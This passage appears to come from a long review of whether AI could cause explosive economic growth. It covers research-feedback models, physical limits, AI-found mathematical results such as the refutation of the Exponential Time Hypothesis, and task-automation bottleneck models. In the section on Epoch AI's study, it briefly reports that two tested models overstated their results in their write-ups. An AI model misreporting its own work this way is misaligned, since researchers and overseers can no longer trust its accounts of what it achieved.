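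Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research effort is 1. For the loop to sustain itself at that return, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, would have to make AI researchers 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9%, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. But one estimate they cite has efficiency improving tenfold a year, which would raise the return to 2.1 and mean the loop is already self-sustaining. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for judging whether an explosion has begun.

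### Low-hanging fruit in AI research

AI research has its own easy discoveries that could be made only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. The standard equation covers all such discoveries with one number, β. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead takes the metaphor of low-hanging fruit literally.

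They imagine people and robots picking apples from the same tree. The robots are cheap and quick but can reach only a share h of the apples, while people can reach them all. Then

apples left = h × e^(−P − R) + (1 − h) × e^(−P),

where P and R measure how much picking the people and the robots have done. Suppose that h is 60%. Robots working alone make fast progress at first, but always leave 40% of the apples. If people have already picked half the tree at random, the robots can improve on that and leave only 20%. Then they are stuck, however many of them there are.

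In the model of Davidson and colleagues, more AI labour keeps raising the rate of progress. Here, each generation of AI instead produces a jump, after which progress returns to the pace that people can manage until a more capable generation arrives. This pattern matches reports from early 2026 that AI agents had made genuine but shallow improvements to well-studied programs before running out of ideas. The jumps would be hard to see in data on overall progress, though, because companies release new models so often that the jumps blur together.

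Better algorithms also make the next robot taller. The loop sustains itself if

(new apples per extra centimetre of reach) × (extra centimetres of reach per apple) > 1.

If each extra centimetre of reach uncovers three apples, and each apple adds half a centimetre of reach, the product is 1.5 and the robots keep growing. Where the tree is sparser and a centimetre uncovers only one apple, the product is 0.5 and they stop growing until people help. Whether AI can keep improving itself therefore depends on how many apples are just above its present reach. The loss of the lowest apples does not settle this, and neither does past research productivity.

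Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate how dense the apples are. They expect AI to do best where ideas are easy to test, as with the instructions and tools that companies build around a finished model, and worst in the main stage of training, where testing a change takes a long time. Tadepalli objects that Cunningham and Shetty treat robots as plentiful, when computing power for research may be the real constraint. The objection is fair, but the apple-picking model is still useful for correcting the assumption that a million copies of a mediocre researcher are equivalent to a million researchers.

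### Why the same theory allows stagnation

If machines do none of the work, every f is zero, so the left side of the explosion condition is also zero and growth fades as population growth fades. The same theory can therefore produce stagnation or explosive growth, depending on whether output can produce more researchers. Davidson considered both outcomes plausible in 2021.

Davidson finds some of the objections to explosive growth partly convincing. He lists diminishing returns to research as an objection, but the theory he relies on already includes them, so evidence of falling research productivity cannot by itself refute the case for explosive growth. The evidence would have to show that β is too high for the loop to overcome.

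*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, asks how high that would be. They consider an economy in which investment can produce every input, including AI workers. If output is proportional to (all inputs)^m, growth explodes when

m + 1/β > 1.

Economists usually set m to 1, because building an exact copy of every factory, office and machine should double output. Any positive 1/β is then enough, so no finite β prevents an explosion. With β at 3.1, 1/β is 0.32 and m can be as low as 0.68, which means that doubling all the machines would have to raise output by only 60%. This strong result depends on the strong assumption that investment can produce every input. Land is an obvious exception, and the review counts land and energy among its main uncertainties.

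Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what would happen if technology stopped improving altogether. If AI workers could do whatever people do, the economy could still grow quickly by building more of them. Growth would exceed 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

They base the cost on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, that much computing cost about $15,000. At that price, the saving rate would have to be at least 20%, which many countries have achieved.

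This is the most direct reply to the claim that ideas are running out, because the model includes no new ideas. But nobody knows how much computing it takes to replace a worker. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth at the same saving rate would be about 6% instead of 30%. The calculation also treats wear and tear as small, although computer chips last only a few years, and it assumes that AI can do physical work as well as office work. In the model, growth can explode without a steady supply of discoveries, but only if AI replaces human labour almost completely.

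### What physical limits would prevent

Nothing physical grows forever, so the return to research must eventually fall below 1. Chan and colleagues accept this, and they still think that AI progress could speed up enormously first. A simple way to add a limit to the hyperbolic equation is

growth rate = a × Y^b × (1 − Y/Y_max),

where Y_max is the highest output that the economy could ever reach. When output is 1% of the maximum, the limit lowers the growth rate by only a hundredth. When it is half the maximum, the limit halves the growth rate. A distant limit therefore has almost no effect on whether an explosion starts, but it always ends one.

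The equation also shows how close the limit would have to be to matter. If growth starts at 3% a year and b = 1, it would reach 30% only if maximum output were at least 39 times present output. With b = 0.55, Roodman's estimate from history, growth speeds up more slowly, so the maximum would have to be about 400 times present output. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, so energy supply in the broadest sense would allow either maximum. At 30% growth, an economy that used energy no more efficiently than today's would need all of that sunlight within about 30 years.

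Limits on technology, land or materials could be much closer. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits would allow. The complaint is justified, but the lack of an estimate isn't evidence that the limits are far away.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes several limits on how capable AI could become. The laws of physics set the most distant limit, but silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might impose one much earlier. An explosion could therefore stop well short of perfect intelligence. Ord adds that nobody can tell from returns measured over a limited range whether progress will keep accelerating beyond it.

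The time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits the speed of progress. He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

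That cannot happen if a round has a minimum length. Training a leading AI model, for example, can take three months or more. If no doubling in Solomonoff's model could take less than three months, chip speed would never become infinite, but it would still rise 16-fold every year. Ord expects AI progress to follow a similar path, speeding up until the rounds cannot get any shorter, then continuing at a fast but steady rate, and finally levelling off. A minimum length therefore rules out the infinities in the equations, but not growth of 30% a year. However, developing a new way to make chips can take decades, and if every round had to wait for that, growth might never get near the 30% threshold.

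Some limits are close enough to stop an explosion soon after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so research can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two necessary steps each take half the computing and AI can improve only one, the whole process can at most become twice as fast. In such cases, the researchers expect growth spurts, with progress speeding up for a while and then slowing until AI can improve the other step too.

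## Whether AI can find ideas that people could not

Estimates of β come from human research, so they measure how hard ideas are for people to find. Some ideas are hard to find because they need an insight that nobody has had. Others are hard because they combine work from fields whose specialists rarely read each other's work, because checking them would take years of tedious effort, or because nearly everyone believes they are false. Machines can search every field's literature and repeat tedious checks with little human effort. If people have missed many of the remaining ideas for such reasons, β could be lower for machine researchers than for human ones.

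### More combinations than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to think ideas need not run out. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), he treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross two varieties to get a third. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, repeat his example of Thomas Edison, who combined the light bulb with the idea of a gas distribution system to get electric lighting for homes.

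A stock of n ideas contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs. The table assumes researchers can test 1,000 pairs a year.

| Existing ideas | Possible pairs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500 years |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 50,000 years |

Each successful combination of ideas produces a new idea that can be paired with existing ones. Weitzman concluded that the number of combinations people can afford to develop eventually limits growth, rather than the number that exist.

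The supply of possible new ideas is not fixed, because each new idea can be paired with existing ones. But most pairs are worthless, and the number of pairs doesn't tell us how many are useful. If people test the most promising pairs first, the yield of each test falls even as the number of untested pairs grows.

In 2018, the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl added AI to this account as a tool for predicting which combinations are worth testing. Suppose one pair in 1,000 is useful. Researchers who test 1,000 random pairs a year find one useful idea, on average. If AI gives them a list on which one pair in 100 is useful, they find ten, as many as ten times the number of researchers would find by testing at random.

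A single improvement of this kind would raise growth only for a while, like any one-off increase in research effort. With β = 3.1, a tenfold increase would eventually leave technology about 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Growth would stay higher only if the predictions kept getting better.

### Why firms might still take small steps

Bazzichi and his co-authors ask whether firms would use AI to combine more distant ideas. Combining similar ideas usually works but brings only a small improvement, while combining very different ideas usually fails but earns more if it succeeds. A firm that succeeds has a monopoly until another firm makes the next innovation.

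If f is again the share of tasks that machines do, then

research effort = (AI work per automated task)^f × (human work per remaining task)^(1 − f).

With f at one half, a hundredfold increase in AI work raises research effort tenfold.

AI makes it easier to combine ideas, especially distant ones, which encourages firms to try more distant combinations. But their rivals have AI too, so the next innovation arrives sooner and each monopoly is shorter. This discourages distant combinations in particular, because a radical success also gives rivals more to build on. Under some conditions, firms therefore try more distant combinations as automation begins, then return to small improvements once it passes a threshold. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations come more often, but its growth can also slow if firms return to small improvements quickly enough.

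This result is theoretical and applies only where firms do research to win temporary monopolies. Drug companies fit that description much better than AI companies that publish proofs for anyone to use. Joshua Gans, another economist Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, finds nearly the reverse order. In his models, weak AI encourages small steps by making familiar research cheaper, and only very capable AI leads scientists to more novel work. Both could be right, because one model varies how many tasks AI does and the other varies how well it does them.

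### Old problems that AI solved in 2026

Mathematics is a useful place to look for ideas that people missed, because many of its problems have been open for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the central conjecture about the answer.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model applied existing mathematical tools where nobody had thought to use them. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced the result in eight attempts, according to a PNAS study reported in Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. People seem to have missed the result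 because hardly anyone was trying to combine the tools they already had.

A reputation for difficulty can have the same effect. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that students and experts may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

Other results took an enormous amount of work. In September, OpenAI's system showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which have been central to the study of fluids since the nineteenth century, can produce infinitely fast flow under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, as many as one person would do in 440 years of full-time employment. Even if an agent gets much less done in an hour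 than a mathematician does, few universities could assign that much labour to one question.

These successes show that decades without progress can be a poor measure of how hard a problem is. They do not show that most ideas are easy for AI to find, because AI companies choose which problems to try, and people hear far more about the solutions than about the failures.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

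3-SAT is a puzzle about on-off switches. It consists of a list of conditions, each of which names three switches and a position for each. A setting of all the switches satisfies a condition if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting satisfies every condition. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each additional switch doubles the work of trying them all.

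People had found much faster methods than that. In August 2026 the record was about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the problem. At that rate, the work doubles with every 2.6 extra switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to such progress. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that there is some number c above zero for which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, researchers could bring 1.307 closer to 1, but not arbitrarily close.

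Two AI models refuted the exponential time hypothesis on the same day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model produced 14 million tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a hundred novels. An OpenAI model also found an algorithm that day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Both companies announced their results on 26 October, with proofs that the program Lean can check.

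Leaving out a factor that matters much less, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any c that Impagliazzo and Paturi could have chosen.

But it shrinks extremely slowly. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, a puzzle with a million switches takes about 2^967,000 steps by the new method and 2^386,000 by the old one. The new method becomes faster only when the number of switches has about 170 digits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical programs already use.

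The algorithm also doesn't help with some hard problems, such as planning delivery routes. Translating route planning into 3-SAT creates so many extra switches that the gain disappears. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the best methods for finding the shortest route through n cities still take roughly 2^n steps.

By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger hypothesis. Researchers mostly used it to argue that other problems have no fast solution. Those problems may still be hard, but these papers are no longer evidence that they are.

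Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of ETH within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. These proofs suggest that people could have refuted ETH themselves, but they don't show that people would have done so soon, because simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one. Most researchers had built on the hypothesis instead of trying to refute it, although Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years.

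People still have work to do when AI finds the ideas. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", according to the journal Science, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo expects AI to do much or most of the solving and people to verify and explain, at least until AI improves again next year.

Some problems may need techniques that nobody has invented. Fortnow still believes this about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He doubts that AI will find the techniques on its own. But in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and less than five years later it was finding proofs itself. He no longer tries to predict what it will prove next.

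### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A computer can divide a large matrix into quarters, and each quarter into quarters, so the saving repeats at every level. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the exponent falls from 3 to about 2.807.

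The table shows what each exponent would mean for two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. It leaves out each formula's constant factor, which can be very large.

| Method or limit | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| Best method by 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Limit that many researchers hoped to approach | 2 | 100 million |

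Progress had almost stopped before AI took over. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reached an exponent of about 2.376 by 1990, and the next three decades of work lowered it by only about 0.005. OpenAI's improvement in October was more than twenty times as large, although someone judging by the earlier pace would have concluded that few opportunities were left.

On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent from October cannot be lowered. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that any general method must use at least n^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, without counting additions. Together, the two results make the exponent exactly 9/4.

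The proof uses the seemingly unrelated problem of checking several separate lists for repeated entries. If an exponent below 9/4 were possible, people could use fast matrix multiplication to compress the networks that do this checking below the minimum size set by an earlier theorem, so no such exponent can exist. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity, was most surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2 at all. A lower limit of 2 is obvious because the answer contains n² numbers, but decades of work had produced nothing higher.

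The two papers have opposite implications for the low-hanging-fruit claim. In October, AI found an improvement that people had failed to find for decades. In November, it proved that no further improvement was possible, so neither people nor machines can achieve the tenfold saving between the last two rows of the table. Huebner inferred his limit on technology from the shape of a curve, whereas this limit is a theorem. Claude proved another result of this kind in November, described in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. It rules out any efficient general formula for the permanent, a quantity computed from a matrix by adding up products of its entries. Better researchers can therefore bring a line of research to its end sooner.

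The limit on the exponent still leaves room for practical improvements. The exponent describes how work grows as matrices become very large, and IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) notes that real speed also depends on constants, memory and hardware. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs.

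Neither the refutation of ETH nor the matrix result raises productivity by itself, because neither gives firms a faster program to use. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* points out that ChatGPT will not suddenly run faster. A practical speed-up in matrix multiplication would make AI cheaper, since AI systems spend much of their computing on it, and cheaper AI could do more research. Williams thinks the ETH result could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas, but somebody would first have to turn its methods into something useful.

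### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, but in most research people also have to decide what to test and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests these decisions on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, to separate good research decisions from fast programming.

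Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each problem. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they started at roughly a quarter of the experts' level. At that pace, results from the start of a year are a poor guide to how efficient the best models will be by its end.

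In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent new methods.

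In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

TasteVal gave the models a problem and measured how efficiently they made progress on it, while Epoch AI needed them to find one particular kind of improvement among a huge number of possibilities. Models may become good at choosing which of several experiments to run next before they become good at thinking of new methods. But one method and two research questions are very small samples, and the models that failed were older than the best now available.

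### Medicines, proteins and materials

Experiments on cells, patients and materials take time, so AI may help most by choosing what to test. Suppose a company needs four years to find a candidate drug and eight to test it, and one candidate in ten works. If AI found candidates instantly, each drug would take eight years instead of twelve. If AI chose better candidates, so that two in ten worked, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

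There is still little evidence on whether AI can find ideas that people could not. Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies which found that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and that it helps firms more if their own experts know the field well enough to reject false leads. They also cite a 2023 finding that language models could not handle complicated materials science questions that required specialist knowledge. That finding is too old to be much evidence about present models.

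Biology offers a better example of AI opening new areas of research. AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists previously had to work out these shapes by experiment, which could take years, and many proteins had never been mapped. Hill and Stein (2026) compared these unmapped proteins with ones whose shapes were already known, and found that basic research on the unmapped proteins increased relative to the others after AlphaFold2 arrived.

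The program therefore seems to have led people to questions they had been neglecting. This may not help them find more treatments, because a protein's shape is only one of the things a drug developer needs to know.

The record across the natural sciences is more mixed. Using papers published from 1980 to 2025, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who do not, but the range of topics they study is 4.63% narrower. The first figure probably overstates AI's effect, since ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is small, but it fits the worry that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. If many of them use similar tools, they may also duplicate each other's work.

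### What a rise in research productivity would look like

AI has clearly made research more productive on some problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In AI research, it now chooses some experiments better than experts do, but it has not yet been shown to reliably invent better methods. In medicine and materials science, there is little evidence so far that AI has increased the number of useful discoveries made for the same money.

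To measure a change in yield, economists would have to decide how to count machine researchers. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, so they would count a computing bill as if it paid for people. Suppose a laboratory makes 10 discoveries a year with 100 people, then spends the same money on AI that does the work of 1,000 people and makes 20 discoveries a year. Its discoveries per dollar would double, but its discoveries per unit of research work would fall by 80%.

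Research productivity, measured as discoveries per dollar, could rise because research had become cheaper, even as ideas got harder to find. This measure shows how much society gets from its research budget. To learn whether ideas are easier for machines to find, and so whether β is lower for them, economists would have to compare discoveries with the amount of work the machines did.

AI companies already have some of the necessary records. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that an earlier OpenAI release contained solutions or progress on 372 major mathematical problems. That figure would be much more informative if OpenAI also reported how many problems it tried and how much computing it used on each. If a model solves fewer and fewer problems as it works through a list, and a better model then solves many of the rest, each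 generation is probably using up the problems it is able to solve. A steady success rate on harder and harder problems would suggest that β is low.

For the wider economy, the useful figures are improvements in crops, medicines and machines relative to all the money spent on finding them, including computing. These will take longer to change. A drug that AI helps to find in 2026 will probably not reach patients until the 2030s, so the number of new drugs approved today is almost useless for judging current AI.

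## How tasks that resist automation limit growth

Most products take many different tasks, and if people have to keep doing some of them, those tasks limit how much anyone can make. A company that could design a thousand drugs a day would still have to recruit patients and wait to see whether they got better. Economists call such tasks weak links, meaning that all of them are needed and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Weak links are probably the best current reason to doubt a growth explosion, because they could keep growth slow even if ideas never ran out.

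Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces much of the theory to Michael Kremer, who also developed the population model of early growth. Kremer's O-ring theory applies a lesson from the 1986 Challenger disaster to production. The space shuttle exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold, and how well the other parts worked made no difference.

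### Two tasks that need each other

Suppose a firm has to write software and then test it, and both tasks matter equally. AI speeds up the writing but not the testing. The effect on the firm's output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of the other:

output = (½ × writing^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × testing^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

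With σ = 0.5, output is 2 ÷ (1/writing + 1/testing). If writing rises from 1 to 10 while testing stays at 1, output rises from 1 to 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8.

| Increase in writing | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.34 times the output | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 100-fold | 1.35 times | 2.0 times | 4.5 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times | no limit |

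When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that more writing cannot raise. Economists' estimates of how well machines substitute for workers are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford use 0.3 for tasks because the published estimates also include firms' ability to switch tasks from people to machines, which makes substitution look easier.

### Baumol's cost disease

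In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why work that barely gets more productive becomes relatively more expensive. A haircut takes about as long now as it did then, but hairdressers earn much more, because otherwise they would have left for industries where pay had risen. Haircuts have therefore become more expensive compared with televisions. If people will not accept more televisions in place of haircuts, they spend a growing share of their money on haircuts.

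This is how the shift to services lowers average growth, though the effect in the United States has probably been only about 0.2 percentage points a year so far. It would be much larger if AI made some sectors improve far faster than others. Suppose an economy spends half its money on machine-made goods and half on personal care. Output grows by 30% a year in goods and 1% in care, and σ is 0.5.

| | Share spent on goods | Growth of the whole economy |
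|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 15.5% |
| After 9 years | 9% | 3.6% |
| After 18 years | 1% | 1.3% |

Goods production keeps growing by 30% a year throughout, but goods become so cheap that their growth hardly counts.

Computers are the best real example. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom, then fell to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, but its price fell even faster, as expected if σ is below 1. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years but weaker evidence about AI, because a machine that can take over new kinds of work could earn a larger share of income even as it gets cheaper.

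Research has weak links too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economist Benjamin Jones that the research steps that are hardest to improve limit how much AI can add to the supply of ideas.

### What free software would be worth

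Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Jones calculates that if everyone could have unlimited software for nothing, the country would be only about 2% richer. The general formula is

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks that become free.

| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
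|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All work that people could do at a computer | one-third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The second row assumes that half of all labour income comes from such work. A 19% gain spread over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year and nearly double American growth, though it looks small for such a drastic change. Conversable Economist expects changes of this size to take a few decades.

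The formula also assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as good at them as the people already doing them, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. More importantly, the calculation values only the tasks that software already does. People could also use unlimited software to automate accounting or control robots, and the 2% excludes those gains. The calculation is a good counterexample to the claim that one extremely productive industry must cause explosive growth in the whole economy, but it is a poor estimate of what AI will add. Jones and Tonetti present it as a warm-up to a model in which machines take over more and more tasks.

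### How much past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's account of the past, a firm automates a task once machines can do it as cheaply as people. The switch saves almost nothing at first because the costs are equal, but the savings grow as the machines improve much faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer writes essays much better today than one did in 1950.

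The growth of TFP then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. For American business since 1950, TFP growth has been −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2% a year, where −0.1 is the baseline, so nearly all of the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

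To get these figures, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms first automate the tasks where labour is most expensive.

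They then ask what would have happened if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost zero, instead of reaching 42%. Better machines would then have added hardly anything to growth, and 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

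The 87% estimate is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which means that TFP would have fallen. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is double the true rate, the estimated lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the effect nearly disappears. The estimates have also changed between versions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti attributed about half of past growth to automation. Growth plausibly depended on machines spreading to new tasks, but nobody has measured how much with any precision.

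### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which automation leads to more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In the model, ideas get harder to find at about the usual estimated rate (β = 3). One simulation continues the pattern of American business since 1950, while the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

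| | Past patterns continue | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

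These figures come from the paper's March 2026 version. Jones's slides from May raise growth in the fast simulation to 13% by 2040 and barely change the slow one.

The gap between the simulations comes almost entirely from how fast machines improve, since Jones and Tonetti keep σ, population growth, saving and the difficulty of finding ideas the same in both. Faster improvement makes firms automate sooner, which strengthens the feedback loop. They measure its strength roughly as

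feedback = (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output.

With human improvement of 0.5% a year and output growth of 3%, the slow case gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. The fast case gives about 2. Growth explodes if the feedback exceeds 1. If it is less than 1, growth eventually settles at

long-run growth = feedback × population growth ÷ (1 − feedback).

In the slow case, feedback is more exactly 0.95, and population is assumed to grow by 1% a year. Long-run growth is then 0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05 = 19% a year, though it would take centuries to get there. With feedback of 0.97, it would be 32%, which is above the threshold for explosive growth. If population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero. The slow simulation is therefore almost useless as a guide to the distant future. Its forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to these assumptions, because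 feedback so close to 1 takes a very long time to have its full effect.

Jones and Tonetti also consider three possibilities for the last human tasks. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people always do 3% of tasks. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

If some tasks always need people, output cannot become infinite, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But there could first be a short period of explosive growth. Suppose machines went from doing 81% of tasks to 95%, and got so good that those tasks cost almost nothing. Everyone could then work on the remaining 5%, and by the model's equations output per person would end up about eight times as high as now. Reaching that level would take about eight years at 30%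 annual growth.

### Whether the model underrates AI

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to an earlier version of the model. He thinks it is a sensible way to measure past automation, but has little to do with AI specifically and would have looked familiar to growth economists ten years ago.

One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would work hardest on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. That is true, but schools, hospitals and builders have been expensive for decades, and inventors have had limited success making them cheaper.

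His point about AI that improves AI is stronger. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so a shortage of care workers slows research as much as it slows everything else. But AI research depends mostly on chips, electricity and programmers, and machines could take over much of that research while people still did most nursing. Davidson and colleagues model software research separately, which is one reason they get an explosion within six years, while Jones and Tonetti's fastest case takes decades.

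Coey also doubts that relationships from the past 40 years will hold, since AI may make it easier to combine earlier discoveries and choose experiments. He suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment, and tasks that people and machines do together. Adding digital workers may change less than it seems to, because machines in the model already replace people completely in the tasks they take over. The effect would depend on how many more tasks digital workers could do. Shared tasks could matter more, because if AI helped nurses and electricians get better at their jobs, human productivity could grow faster than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey admits that listing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

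Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give an idea of how fast that is. When capital's share of income is stable,

growth of output per person ≈ human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ).

If σ is 0.3 and human improvement is 0.5%, growth of 30% would require machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year. That is about twelve times the rate since 1950 and five times the rate in the computer industry. People would go from doing 19% of tasks today to about 2% after ten years.

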